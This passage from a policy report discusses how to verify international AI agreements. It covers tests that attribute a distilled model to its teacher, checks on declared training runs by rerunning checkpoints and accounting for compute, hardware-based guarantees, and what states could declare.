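Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, need only ordinary text from the suspect and the candidates. Their method, SCOUT, replaces each word with its part of speech and counts runs of three to five, such as determiner–adjective–noun. It measures how far the suspect's patterns are from each candidate's and then corrects for how close the candidates are to one another:

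Z = (distance from suspect to candidate − usual distance from other candidates) / spread of those distances

The candidate with the lowest *Z* is the likeliest teacher, and if the runner-up is too close, SCOUT names nobody.

Jang and colleagues compared SCOUT with Rawat and colleagues' method on two groups of 19 small student models. In the table, a false accusation means the method named another model as the teacher after the researchers had removed the true teacher from the candidates.

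| Training material | Method | Teachers found | False accusations | False accusations, teacher new to the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rawat and colleagues | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Mathematics | SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation | Rawat and colleagues | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Conversation | SCOUT | 15 | 0 | 0 |

No false accusations in 19 tries is encouraging, but a method that wrongly accused 15 percent of the time would still produce that result in about one of every twenty 19-try tests. SCOUT's inventors also ran the comparison, so somebody else should repeat it.

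Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve models that developers had distilled from R1 and then trained further, ten of them without any more R1 text. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve. In mathematics, it needed about 100 prompts to do so. A state could supply that many answers for an ancestry test without giving away much training material.

SCOUT can't show that a model is free of distillation, and Jang and colleagues warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use". They found that further fine-tuning on examples can make an earlier teacher model impossible to identify, and that accuracy drops sharply when the candidate teachers include closely related models. They haven't yet tested SCOUT against anyone trying to evade it. An inspector could ask questions after a match, but couldn't conclude from finding none that a declared list was complete.

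A student model's opinions are an even weaker guide to its teacher than its grammar is. The company CTGT trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps. The student said there was evidence, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, so a check for inherited censorship would have missed its connection to DeepSeek.

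Researchers published more evidence about open-weight models in August 2026. They gave several models 90 questions and compared the results with hidden reasoning from closed American models. On certain prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. Inkling and a DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could, for example, have learned the style from another model that had itself learned from Claude. The findings fit the accusations against Moonshot, but an inspector would need other evidence before calling a declaration false.

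### What a state can still declare

Large training runs are much easier to check than finished models because they need thousands of chips for months. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that chips are being used as declared and that nobody is using large numbers of chips for anything undeclared.

To check a declared run, the state could save the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training on computers that both sides guard, and see whether they got the same result. If the state had faked a share *s* of the intervals and inspectors checked *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake would be about

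1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If 5 percent are faked and 60 are checked, the chance of catching at least one fake is 95 percent. The guarded computers could also search the training data for another model's outputs without showing it to the inspectors, which might reveal a teacher model more reliably than testing the finished student. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could design code and data to fool such reruns, and that researchers still need to develop ways to detect this deception.

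Inspectors could look for undeclared runs by comparing a data centre's capacity with its declared work:

unexplained compute = N × t × r − D

*N* is the number of chips, *t* is the time in seconds, *r* is the number of operations each chip performs per second, and *D* is the declared total. Inspectors would have to estimate *r*, for instance from power use. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If the estimate of *r* is off by 10 percent, the error is 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly enough to hide the pretraining of DeepSeek's base model. A 1 percent error could still hide 400 passes of the earlier distillation example. This kind of accounting could work for the largest training runs, but it would miss student models trained on the outputs of the models those runs produce.

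*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that could confirm that a run had stayed below a compute limit, or that a model had passed a safety test, without revealing the exact amount of compute or the score. Inspectors could then match every public model to a verified run and investigate any model that had none. Models kept private would escape this check, and so would many derived models, unless inspectors used ancestry tests to link them to their parents. Across 100,000 models made from Qwen, a 1 percent error rate in those tests would mean 1,000 mistakes.

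Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. Reinhold and colleagues rejected using secure chips to compare exploits because the country that makes the chips could build in a secret way to read the data. China would have the same objection to security features in Nvidia's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest separate monitoring devices that both sides examine beforehand, some of which could be added to existing data centres. Much of this technology has yet to be built or seriously tested. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner, though Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well they would work.

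Chips are simpler to declare than training runs because a state can report how many it owns and where they are without saying what it uses them for. Inspectors can count the chips, but they would also have to look for hidden data centres.

A developer gives up little by declaring a planned release if it is about to publish the model anyway. Anyone can check compliance by watching for models that appear without notice, but by the time one appears, its weights are public. The declaration would therefore need to come with a waiting period long enough for others to test the model and prepare. Thinking Machines Lab's one-week delay for Inkling 2 Small was a short, voluntary version of such a waiting period.

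States could also declare the derived models they know about. A developer knows which versions it has made and which teacher models it deliberately used, so an entry could name the base model, the teachers and the training compute. The developer can't list what strangers have made from a download. A fair rule would cover only what a state or its developers knew, but inspectors would then have to prove that an omission was deliberate. An ancestry test can't show what a developer knew, so that evidence would have to come from the developer's records or from someone who worked there.
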